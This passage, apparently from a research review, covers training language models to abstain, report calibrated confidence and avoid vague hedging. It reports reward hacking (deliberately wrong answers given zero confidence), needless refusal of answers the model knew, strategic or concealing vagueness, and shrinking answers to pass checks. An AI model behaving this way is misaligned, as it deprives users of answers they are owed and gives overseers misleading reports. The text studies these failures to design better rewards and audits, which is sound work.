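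But the explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with TruthRL on PopQA without any documents. Before training, more than half of even the model's most confident 37 percent of answers were wrong, so answering everything must have lost points at L = 1. The trained model still answered 20 percent of the questions and got 71 percent of those right. It may have avoided collapse because it reasoned before deciding, which could give it a better signal than a bounded readout, but nobody has tested this.

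To fix this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and they apply the threshold only after training.

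## Training a confidence report and deciding afterwards

A model that has to answer every training question can't learn to decline, but it can learn to attach a confidence report to each answer, giving the probability that the answer is right. The deployer can later compare that probability with a threshold. This works only if the reward favours accurate reports over exaggerated ones.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

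An obvious way to penalise a bad report is by its distance from the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right and reports confidence c. It loses 1 − c if it is right and c if it is wrong, so its average loss is

0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c

An honest report of 70 percent receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a claim of certainty receives only 0.30. Training on this penalty would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

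Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, solves the problem. If p is the true chance of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when c equals p. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 70 percent, 0.25 for a report of 90 percent and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report does better on average than the true probability.

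A proper rule rewards honesty but can't supply knowledge, so an honest report may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90 percent confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong one with 10 percent confidence loses only 0.01. If the stated confidence equals p, the chance that the answer is right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

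This reward is closely related to the error penalties behind Chow's rule. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards of this general kind are equivalent to averaging a quiz score over many thresholds. Suppose the quiz with threshold t is rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention scores 0, and the model answers whenever its reported confidence is above t. RLCR's reward is then exactly twice the model's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. TruthRL, by contrast, trains for a single penalty.

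Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from several passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the right answer was often uncertain. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the last three columns show averages over six other question sets not used in training.

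| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

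Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by less than one point. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because recalibrating on a few hundred marked answers can often correct confidence that is consistently too high or too low. The token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness were badly overconfident, but they ranked its HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's reports did, with an AUROC of 0.72. The results on other questions are stronger evidence for RLCR, which had an AUROC of 0.68 while no alternative exceeded 0.60. But its calibration error on those questions was still large, at 0.21, so a deployer who released only answers with a reported confidence of at least 90 percent could release many more errors than intended.

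On maths problems, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A separate classifier had the same calibration error and separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR), but it required training and running a second large model.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

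### How a calibration reward can teach wrong answers

Using the Brier penalty as the whole reward can train a model to give wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of getting a hard question right. If it gives its best answer and honestly reports 30 percent, its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it writes nonsense and reports 0 percent, its penalty is zero, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the report is perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

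Adding a reward for correctness removes the incentive, provided that the reward is large enough.

| Reward | Best answer, 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness, with the Brier penalty counted twice | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness and the Brier penalty equally weighted | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness counted twice, with the Brier penalty | 0.39 | 0 |

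If the Brier penalty has k times the weight of correctness, a model that answers and honestly reports its confidence p scores p − kp(1 − p) on average. For k above 1, that is positive only when p is above 1 − 1/k. At double weight, the model therefore does better by giving up, which scores zero, on any question it has less than a 50 percent chance of getting right. This creates a threshold for abstaining that the designers didn't intend. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it is riskier because it has no upper limit. Even at equal weight, it makes giving up the better choice below about 65 percent.

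Tan and colleagues looked for this behaviour in three small models and marked any reply such as "I don't know" as wrong. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed. The harder questions lack passages needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and the Brier penalty equally weighted | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
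| Correctness, with the Brier penalty counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Under the same reward, the other two models also declined most questions, Qwen3 4B 94 percent of them and Gemma 4 E2B nearly 100 percent. With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic.

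Tan and colleagues also published some of Qwen2.5 3B's replies from the last step of its training with the double penalty. On one question, all eight replies named the same company or a shortened form of it, with confidence 60 or 70. On another, six of the eight were "Unknown" or something similar with confidence 0, and the other two gave an answer, with confidence 60 and 70. On a third, all eight amounted to "Unknown" with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but the pattern fits a hidden threshold of 50 percent.

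"Unknown" can be a reasonable reply when the necessary passage is missing, and many users would prefer it to a guess. But the model no longer gives its best guess or the chance that the guess is right, so a deployer with a lower threshold can't recover either. The reported confidence of zero is also misleading, because it is the chance that "Unknown" will be marked right rather than the chance that the model's best guess would have been.

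A model with an incentive to give up doesn't always do so. With the double penalty, the same model fell to zero accuracy on one collection of maths problems but lost almost no accuracy on another, even though it answered only about a third of the second collection's hard problems correctly. Tan and colleagues don't establish what determines whether a model learns to give up during training.

Equal weights close the loophole, but Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty. With weight α on correctness and an honest report, the average reward is

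p(α − 1 + p)

At equal weights, α is 1 and the reward is p², so raising the chance of being right from 0 to 1 percent adds only 0.0001. At α = 2, the same improvement adds 0.0101, about a hundred times as much. With equal weights, a model that always fails on a question and reports zero confidence therefore gains almost no reward when it first starts to improve.

The results for Qwen3 4B fit this account. The model declined 27 percent of the hard HotpotQA questions before training, 25 percent after training with equal weights, and 6 percent after training for correctness alone. Its accuracy on the hard questions was 18.9 percent after training with equal weights and 21.3 percent after training for correctness alone. A reward that favoured correctness more strongly might avoid this small loss.

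### A report in place of an abstention

Che and colleagues tested the confidence report on the same mixture of trivia questions that had made their models stop answering. The reward gave correctness twice the weight of the Brier penalty.

The reward pushes the reported confidence, c, towards the probability that the answer is right, p, with a strength of 2(p − c). If the model reports zero confidence in an answer that is 90 percent likely to be right, the push is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. In the earlier experiments, the push towards answering shrank almost to zero as answers became rare. Here every question produces both an answer and a report, so training never runs out of evidence.

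In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, coverage rose from 47 percent to between 78 and 81 percent, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 98 percent coverage, 94 percent accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

A linear probe read the models' confidence from their internal activations at the end of the question, so the models did not state it in words or numbers. The probe limited the smaller model's results, because at first it led the system to release only 47 percent of answers to questions that the model got right more than 90 percent of the time. Because the confidence came from a probe, it is also unclear whether a stated percentage would improve in the same way. It might not, because Kumaran found that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit. Damani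 and colleagues did train stated percentages successfully, but they used equal weights and had not chosen their questions to provoke a collapse.

### Train for accuracy, then select

A simpler approach leaves confidence out of the main training. Zhang and colleagues propose TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They train the model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fit a separate confidence estimator to the trained model and withhold the answers that the estimator scores lowest.

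They arrived at this method by asking why TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, does better than filtering the original model's answers. At a fixed coverage, a system can make fewer errors by turning wrong answers into right ones, which they call answering ability, or by choosing better which answers to withhold, which they call distinguishing ability.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A new system answers 70 of them and withholds 30, of which the original model had got 24 wrong. Among the 70 it answers, it corrects five of the original errors and introduces two new ones. The number of errors left is

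40 − (5 − 2) − 24 = 13

so the selective risk is 13/70, or 18.6 percent. Without the improvement in the answers themselves, it would have been 16/70, or 22.9 percent.

Zhang and colleagues applied this calculation to three open models and three collections of factual questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original models had got 84 percent wrong, about the same as the 85 percent for answers withheld using semantic entropy. TruthRL was no better at deciding when to abstain than a good filter on the original model. Its advantage came from more accurate answers, which reduced its selective risk by about 5 percentage points on average.

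If so, training for accuracy and adding a filter should do about as well as TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues compared the two at the same coverage, using a probe as the filter and training TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining. Accuracy training with the probe, which they call TAPS, had an average selective risk of 25.96 percent, compared with 27.45 percent for TruthRL and 31.37 percent for a probe on the original model. TAPS beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons.

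TAPS's advantage over TruthRL depends heavily on one model. TAPS won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, by an average of 5 points. On the other two models it won eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are also less independent than they seem, because the three versions of TruthRL usually answered nearly the same share of questions. The results show that TAPS can match abstention training on these tasks, but they are weak evidence that it is better in general.

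Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2 to 6 percentage points in every setting. It also damaged the models' own confidence signals, most severely in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

### Training the selector

The confidence estimator can be a language model. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and marked them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether an answer was right from the question and answer alone. The original model wrote the answers, and the trained copy, called the selector, decided which ones to release. After recalibration, the selector replaced the P(True) filter.

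Averaged over two thresholds, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut selective risk from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. The results for each threshold show where each improvement came from. Points are per question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for declining, and some entries are calculated from the published figures.

| Questions and threshold | Filter: coverage | Risk | Points | Selector: coverage | Risk | Points |
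|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | +0.14 | 40.9% | 16.2% | +0.22 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.00 | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.05 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.17 | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.05 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.01 | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.05 |

At the lower threshold on TriviaQA, the selector answered almost as many questions as the old filter, with fewer errors. At the higher threshold, the old filter had released almost no answers, but the selector released enough to make the system usable. Refitting the old filter's score on the same 8,000 marked answers did not improve it, so the selector must have learned something about the answers that the original score did not capture.

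On NQ-Open, the selector scored below a system that always abstains. It ranked answers much better than the old filter did (AUROC 0.79 against 0.65), but its probabilities were still too high. About a third of the answers it rated above 85 percent were wrong.

Strict marking explains part of this shortfall. The human review of 150 responses found 40 right answers that the automatic marker had rejected. Correcting those cases brought the selector's score on NQ-Open so close to zero that Terven and colleagues could not distinguish it from always abstaining, while the advantage on TriviaQA remained.

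They also trained the answering model to say "I don't know", using four variants of reinforcement learning with three runs of each. No variant matched the old filter's average score on TriviaQA, and the differences between variants changed from run to run. This was a weak trial, since each run used only about 500 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector. But the 12 runs took nearly 24 hours of computing, while the three selector runs took less than two, so the selector was the better choice when computing time is limited.

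### Inside the model or outside it?

A threshold set outside the model is easy to change, so one model with a good confidence report could serve either the airline or its customer in the refund example. Ordinary software can also apply two cutoffs to the same report, one for hedging and a higher one for committing. TruthRL offers much less control, because retraining with a different reward for abstaining barely changed how often the model answered.

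The withheld answers also still exist, so the deployer can grade a sample of them to find out how many were right. If the model has instead learned to say "I don't know", someone has to make it answer first.

But the decision can stay outside the model only if someone is there to make it. People who download a model and talk to it directly get whatever it outputs, with no selector in between. Even where there is a selector, it can only release or withhold a finished answer. An assistant booking a trip has to decide partway through whether to search or ask, and a confidence report that arrives with the finished booking is too late to inform that decision.

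Abstention training may also add something that a filter can't. Zhang and colleagues applied a probe to TruthRL's answers for Qwen3-8B, and at low coverage this combination matched or beat TAPS on two of the three question collections. At higher coverage TAPS did better, and the combination could never answer a question that TruthRL had declined. With the training objective that Arora and colleagues tested on competition maths, the model became much more cautious when its instructions asked for caution, which suggests that a built-in decision need not be fixed.

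For short factual questions, the evidence favours keeping the threshold outside the model. This loses little or no accuracy and avoids the collapse, and the deployer can correct the threshold with a few hundred marked answers from real users. The developer can still train the model to give a better confidence report. The case is much weaker for longer tasks, because these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and questions with short, easily marked answers.

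Questions with no right answer are also a problem for the confidence report. Tan and colleagues ask whether a model that lacks necessary information should say "not enough information" with 100 percent confidence or guess with confidence near zero. They mark the first reply as wrong, so the model learns to give the second. The first would usually serve a user better, and a developer who wants it has to include such questions in training and mark that reply as right.

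Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can mark, because a language model used as a grader may give credit to hedged text. If the grader accepts some vague replies as right, a model can get the correctness reward without committing to an answer. Its confidence report will then predict both whether the answer is true and how lenient the grader is.

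## Why vague answers pay, and how training can make them costly

A grader that gives credit for vague text changes which reply scores best. In the earlier example with L = 9, abstaining scores 0, and an informative hedge scores 0.7 if its best guess is right and −2 if it is wrong. Suppose the grader also gives any vague hedge 0.1 for being on topic and containing nothing false.

| Confidence | Commit | Informative hedge | Abstain | Best reply if vagueness earns 0.1 | Best reply if vagueness loses 0.1 |
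|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.0 | −0.38 | 0 | Vague hedge | Abstain |
| 76% | −1.4 | 0.05 | 0 | Vague hedge | Informative hedge |
| 80% | −1.0 | 0.16 | 0 | Informative hedge | Informative hedge |
| 98% | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0 | Commit | Commit |

The vague hedge scores 0.1 at every confidence level, so it always beats abstaining. It also beats the informative hedge when 2.7p − 2 is less than 0.1, which means below about 78 percent confidence, and it beats committing below 91 percent. It is therefore the best-scoring reply below about 78 percent. A model trained with this grader would never score higher by saying "I don't know". It would also stop offering its best guess between 74 and 78 percent confidence, where the guess is worth more to the user than no answer.

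If the grader instead deducts 0.1 for a vague hedge, abstaining always scores higher than being vague. If the grader raises the credit for a vague hedge to 0.6, the informative hedge is never the best reply, and the model scores highest by being vague up to 96 percent confidence and committing above that.

Raising the penalty for errors, L, makes vagueness more attractive. A model that can only commit or be vague should commit when its confidence is above (L + 0.1) / (L + 1). This threshold is 10 percent with no penalty, 55 percent at L = 1 and 91 percent at L = 9. A developer who raises L to reduce hallucination, but keeps a grader that gives credit for vague answers, may replace false answers with vague ones.

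Automated graders do seem to be lenient towards vague answers. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model write vaguer versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research. Reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the resulting pairs, and they chose the vague version more often than people did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, also favoured vague answers more than people did. The researchers suggest that vague statements are penalised less in the training data because they are harder to prove false, but they did not test this explanation. Their vague answers still made broad claims that evidence could contradict, such as that exercise "supports health", so a reply that makes no claims at all might fare worse.

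### Four causes of the same sentence

Suppose an assistant answers the aspirin question with "Some medicines can interact, so it is important to be careful." The sentence could have any of these causes:

- Real doubt. The model has no answer good enough to give. It should have said so, but the user has not missed a good answer.
- Habit. Sentences like this are common in medical text and in the replies used for training, so the model produces them on medical topics whatever it knows.
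- Blame avoidance. The model has a good answer, but graders or deployers have punished errors and let vague replies through, so training has favoured vagueness.
- Deliberate concealment. The model has a good answer and is vague in order to keep it from the user, for example to hide a mistake it made earlier.

The wording of a vague answer doesn't show whether it comes from real doubt, habit, a strategy for scoring well or concealment. One test is to require a specific answer, with no option to abstain. If the model's forced answers are mostly wrong, real doubt is the likely cause. If they are mostly right, the next test is whether the model becomes more vague when the grader gives more credit for vagueness and nothing else changes. A model that does is responding to its score, while one that is equally vague under every grader is probably showing a habit. Concealment requires stronger evidence,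 such as written reasoning that contains the answer and a plan to withhold it.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, produced much of this evidence on abstentions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 750 factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". One grader was a language model set so strictly that it accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. This grader rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct answers to training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

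After training, Llama declined to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had previously known, on questions it had never seen in training. It still named the capital of Kazakhstan. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94 percent of the capitals it had declined. In another experiment, they used a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the 12 training answers. Llama declined 5 percent of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90 percent when it rejected them all. Llama's overall abstention rate stayed between 6 and 8 percent, so a developer watching only that figure would have missed the change.

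These results show that Llama had good answers and that the grader caused it to withhold them. But the grader was absent when Llama faced the new questions, so by then it was declining out of habit. A model trained to avoid blame can therefore keep declining after training without calculating anything.

Yue and Vance found that a grader's effect on the form of a model's answers carried over to new questions. When the grader rewarded long answers, the trained models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The study did not cover vague replies, but a grader that credits vague wording would probably have a similar effect, because a model can write vaguely about anything.

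The evidence for deployed models is much weaker. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) lists "strategic vagueness", which it defines partly by the aim of avoiding accountability, among ten kinds of hidden intention in language models. The researchers wrote five prompts likely to bring out each kind and tried them on three publicly available models. Human annotators found at least one example from every model. The models therefore sometimes give such replies, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often. The results also can't show that the models aimed to avoid accountability, because the annotators judged only the text. Nobody measured whether the models had a better answer to give.

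### How well hedges track errors

If models hedged only when they were uncertain, hedging would be a good warning of error. *Wrong with Confidence* tested this on five open-weight models with 142 factual questions, each posed both in full and with a key detail removed. The models were not asked to state their confidence, so any hedging was unprompted.

The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where chance is 0.5. The figure is low mainly because neither answer is hedged in about two thirds of the pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and these pairs count as ties.

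Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64.0 percent of the time compared with 40.2 percent. But a user who double-checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors.

Removing a key detail from a question did not clearly make the models hedge their wrong answers more often, as it should have. For example, one question about the Apache leader Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of these incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52 percent of those answers were wrong. They hedged 27.3 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3 percent of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be chance. The models mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7 percent of their answers to incomplete questions.

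The study probably overstates the lack of warning a little. It grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some answers counted as unhedged may have signalled doubt. The models also had instructions to answer concisely, which may have discouraged caveats.

These results are evidence against penalising or rewarding every hedging word. A blanket penalty would remove a weak but real signal, and a blanket reward would add caveats that carry no information. Training has to reward hedges that match an answer's chance of being right.

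### Scoring what a reader can infer

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a text by how well it prepares a reader to answer a question. They call a model linguistically calibrated if readers can make calibrated forecasts from its text. In training, the model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then sees a related question, which the model has not seen, and uses only the paragraph to give a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

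Suppose the model's evidence supports answer A at 60 percent, B at 30 percent and C at 10 percent, and these figures are accurate. The table gives the average reward for three paragraphs the model might write.

| Paragraph | Reader's probabilities for A, B and C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| States the evidence as it is | 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.90 |
| Says that opinions vary | 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.10 |
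| Presents A as certain | 98%, 1%, 1% | −1.85 |

The vague paragraph ranks below the informative one because it leaves the reader to guess, but it still ranks above false certainty. That order is right if the reader will act on the answer.

Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic from the model, had another model merge them into a summary with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to write such summaries directly. Second, they used reinforcement learning with the reader's reward. A human reader would have been far too slow, so they used small language models to extract the possible answers from the paragraph and then give each a probability.

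Readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the resulting model than with a version trained only to be factually correct, and the resulting model was at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science questions unlike those in training. Readers' forecasts were about as well calibrated as with GPT-4, although GPT-4 was far more accurate.

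However, the method only penalizes vagueness where a question tests it. In a short biography of the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne, the trained model wrote that it was "certain" he had had a profound impact on the sport's cars, a claim that is very hard to prove wrong. Band and colleagues think the model's high accuracy on biographies came partly from making less precise claims. Some of its hedges were also misleading. The biography expressed uncertainty about whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he is South African, so a reader would have been better off with no birthplace.

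*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the wording after the model has answered. It uses a list of hedging phrases, each with the range of confidence that a group of language models assigns to it, and has a model rewrite the answer to match phrases at the target confidence. This can make a flat statement suitably cautious, but it can't make a vague answer specific, because the rewriting has to preserve the original meaning.

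### Rewarding correct detail

In longer answers, a model can avoid errors by saying less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the main part of their reward only if every claim in an answer was supported. If each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims passes 23 percent of the time and one with six claims passes 53 percent.

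The models learned to write less. On questions about a supplied document, the share of MiMo-7B's answers that were fully supported rose from 35 to 82 percent, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2, even though the reward included a small penalty for thin answers. The researchers call this an evasive strategy. The model also learned caution faster than knowledge. On trivia questions, its error rate fell sharply in about the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose substantially only later.

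The obvious correction is to reward correct detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, gave an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, a score of

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F)

plus a bonus if a language model judged the answer better than the original model's. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail, with λ setting the balance. The table compares three possible answers at different values of λ, leaving out the bonus.

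| Answer | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 claims, all right | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| 10 claims, 8 right | 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| 20 claims, 12 right | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.85 |

When the reward for detail is 0.1, the shortest answer scores highest, and at 0.2 the one with ten claims does. At 0.5, the answer with eight false claims scores highest because its extra correct claims outweigh them. Too strong a reward for detail therefore teaches the model to bluff.

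The reward includes the bonus because a model can give correct details about the wrong thing. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was. The model said he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Training with all three parts of the reward made their model both more accurate and more specific. Its rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six sets of questions, and its answers contained 23 percent more supported detail.

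Wang, Yang and colleagues had less success. When they rewarded answers for containing as many claims as the original model's, the answers became longer but were the least accurate of any version they tried on all three long-form tests. Their reward counted wrong claims as well as right ones, while Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported claims.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, counts false claims and omissions separately, revealing a tradeoff that a single overall score would have hidden. A judge compares the model's caption with another caption, checks each difference against the image, and rates how serious each error is. When every error counted equally, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. When the most serious errors, mainly false claims, counted twice as much as the least serious, false claims fell to 1.32 but missing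 facts rose to 0.92.

The system also deals with hedging directly. The judge marks "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows red, but accepts it if the image is unclear. A caption that gives the judge nothing to compare gets a neutral score instead of a perfect one. On top of this, the system multiplies the reward by

exp(−c × (number of ambiguous phrases − free quota))

whenever the number exceeds the quota, which grows with the caption's length. This last penalty is cruder than the judge's rule because it counts phrases such as "possibly" whether or not the image is clear. A model can avoid it by looking more carefully, but also by deleting "possibly" and stating the same guess as a fact.

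### Charging for needless abstention

Penalising vague answers may push a model into saying "I don't know" instead. Che and colleagues showed that a model can stop answering almost entirely when errors are penalised but abstaining is not. Yue and Vance saw a similar outcome even with an accurate grader. On one hard question set, four of the six Qwen models they trained with the answer key ended up declining every question.

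One remedy is to charge for abstaining, but a flat charge also falls on abstentions that were justified. A developer who has the answer key can instead make the model answer anyway and charge C only if that forced answer is right. Abstaining then loses pC on average, so the model should answer when 10p − 9 is at least −pC, or

p ≥ 9 / (10 + C)

| Charge | Threshold if every abstention pays | Threshold if only needless ones pay |
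|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 9 | 0% | 47% |

The targeted penalty is milder, because a model with no information about a question is penalized very little for declining it. Both penalties still lower the confidence at which the model answers, so either will train it to guess if the penalty is larger than what the user actually loses by going without an answer.

Without an answer key, the developer needs another way to tell which abstentions are needless. A strict automated grader can misjudge this badly, as the former-state capitals show. A majority vote of five graders did no better, because they were uncertain in the same cases. A lenient grader errs in the opposite direction. When trained with a lenient grader at its default setting, Llama never learned to abstain and gave 18 wrong answers per hundred new questions, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key.

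Yue and Vance found that they could train the model without a grader. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, then rewarded it for giving the most common answer where the samples mostly agreed and for abstaining where they did not. This did about as well on new questions as training with the answer key, and the models declined to name only about one in ten of the former-state capitals they had known. But this method can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. It would reward the model for repeating the error, which might make the model more willing to state it.

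Developers can also retrain the reward models that grade answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of replies that people had compared, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing reply to be vague, and trained reward models to keep preferring the winner. The reward models' disagreement with people on vague answers fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their performance on a general test barely changed.

The vague reply loses in every new pair, so this training could teach a reward model that a specific reply is always better, even when it is false. The researchers saw some overcorrection after similar training against list formatting, when disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. Adding pairs in which a cautious reply beats a specific but false one should reduce this risk.

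### When a less definite answer is right

A less specific answer can be the best one available. If a model is unsure of somebody's exact date of birth, it might give only the year. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats this loss of precision as an alternative to words like "probably". Its method samples many answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and writes increasingly broad claims that cover more of the groups. It then uses questions with known answers to find how broad the claims must be to reach a target accuracy.

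"Born in 1994" is still a commitment, because a birth certificate could prove it wrong. When asked for more certainty about a birth date of 8 May 1994, the same system also gave an empty answer, that the person was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate. Grading on accuracy alone would not distinguish these two replies, especially since Jiang and colleagues changed their grading so that general answers would not lose marks. A grader also has to consider how many possibilities each claim rules out.

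Some questions have no precise answer. The word "heap" has no exact boundary, so a model that said exactly how many grains of sand make a heap would be making the number up. The best reply says that there is no exact number and explains why. That is a definite claim about the word, so it is not a vague hedge.

Contested questions are harder. If someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, "people have different views" is a vague hedge. But declaring one side right with 90 percent confidence may be worse, because it presents a disputed moral judgement as if it were a measurement. An assistant can describe the main arguments and the disagreements underlying them, such as how much animals suffer and how much that suffering matters. Someone who knows the debate could check that description for mistakes, even though it doesn't pick a side.

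Rewarding specificity could train a model not to give such replies. Most of the experiments above used questions with checkable answers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues chose scientific questions for their vagueness test because vague answers to those are a clear fault. A developer who applies the same rewards to moral or political questions would penalise the model for not taking a side. Those questions need a different marking guide that gives credit for describing the disagreement accurately, but none for merely saying that it exists.

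## Auditing a model for noncommittal answers it did not need to give

Forced answers can show whether a model had a good answer when it declined or gave a vague reply. An audit built on them has five steps:

1. Collect the replies in which the model declined or gave a vague answer.
2. Ask the same questions again with no option to decline or be vague, grade these forced answers, and correct for lucky guesses.
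3. Estimate how likely each forced answer was to be right.
4. Count the replies for which that estimate is above the confidence threshold for answering. The model didn't need to withhold these answers.
5. Repeat the audit with only one thing changed, such as the grader, the audience or the penalty for errors.

### Collecting the replies

An audit should not count an informative hedge as noncommittal. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about a robot's surroundings, treats "Most likely red" as an answer. A developer who uses Kirichenko and colleagues' broader definition of abstention could count such hedges as noncommittal.

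Searching for set phrases such as "I don't know" misses many abstentions. Moon told 12 versions of four small open models to abstain below a given confidence threshold, then used a language model to grade each full reply. The grader classified about 20 percent of the replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those had no abstention phrase in the first sentence. On a random sample, the grader matched hand-checked labels 97 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a simpler program that looked for phrases and matching answers.

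### Forcing an answer

It is best to ask for the forced answer in a separate conversation, so that an earlier refusal can't influence it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then asked the same questions again with that option.

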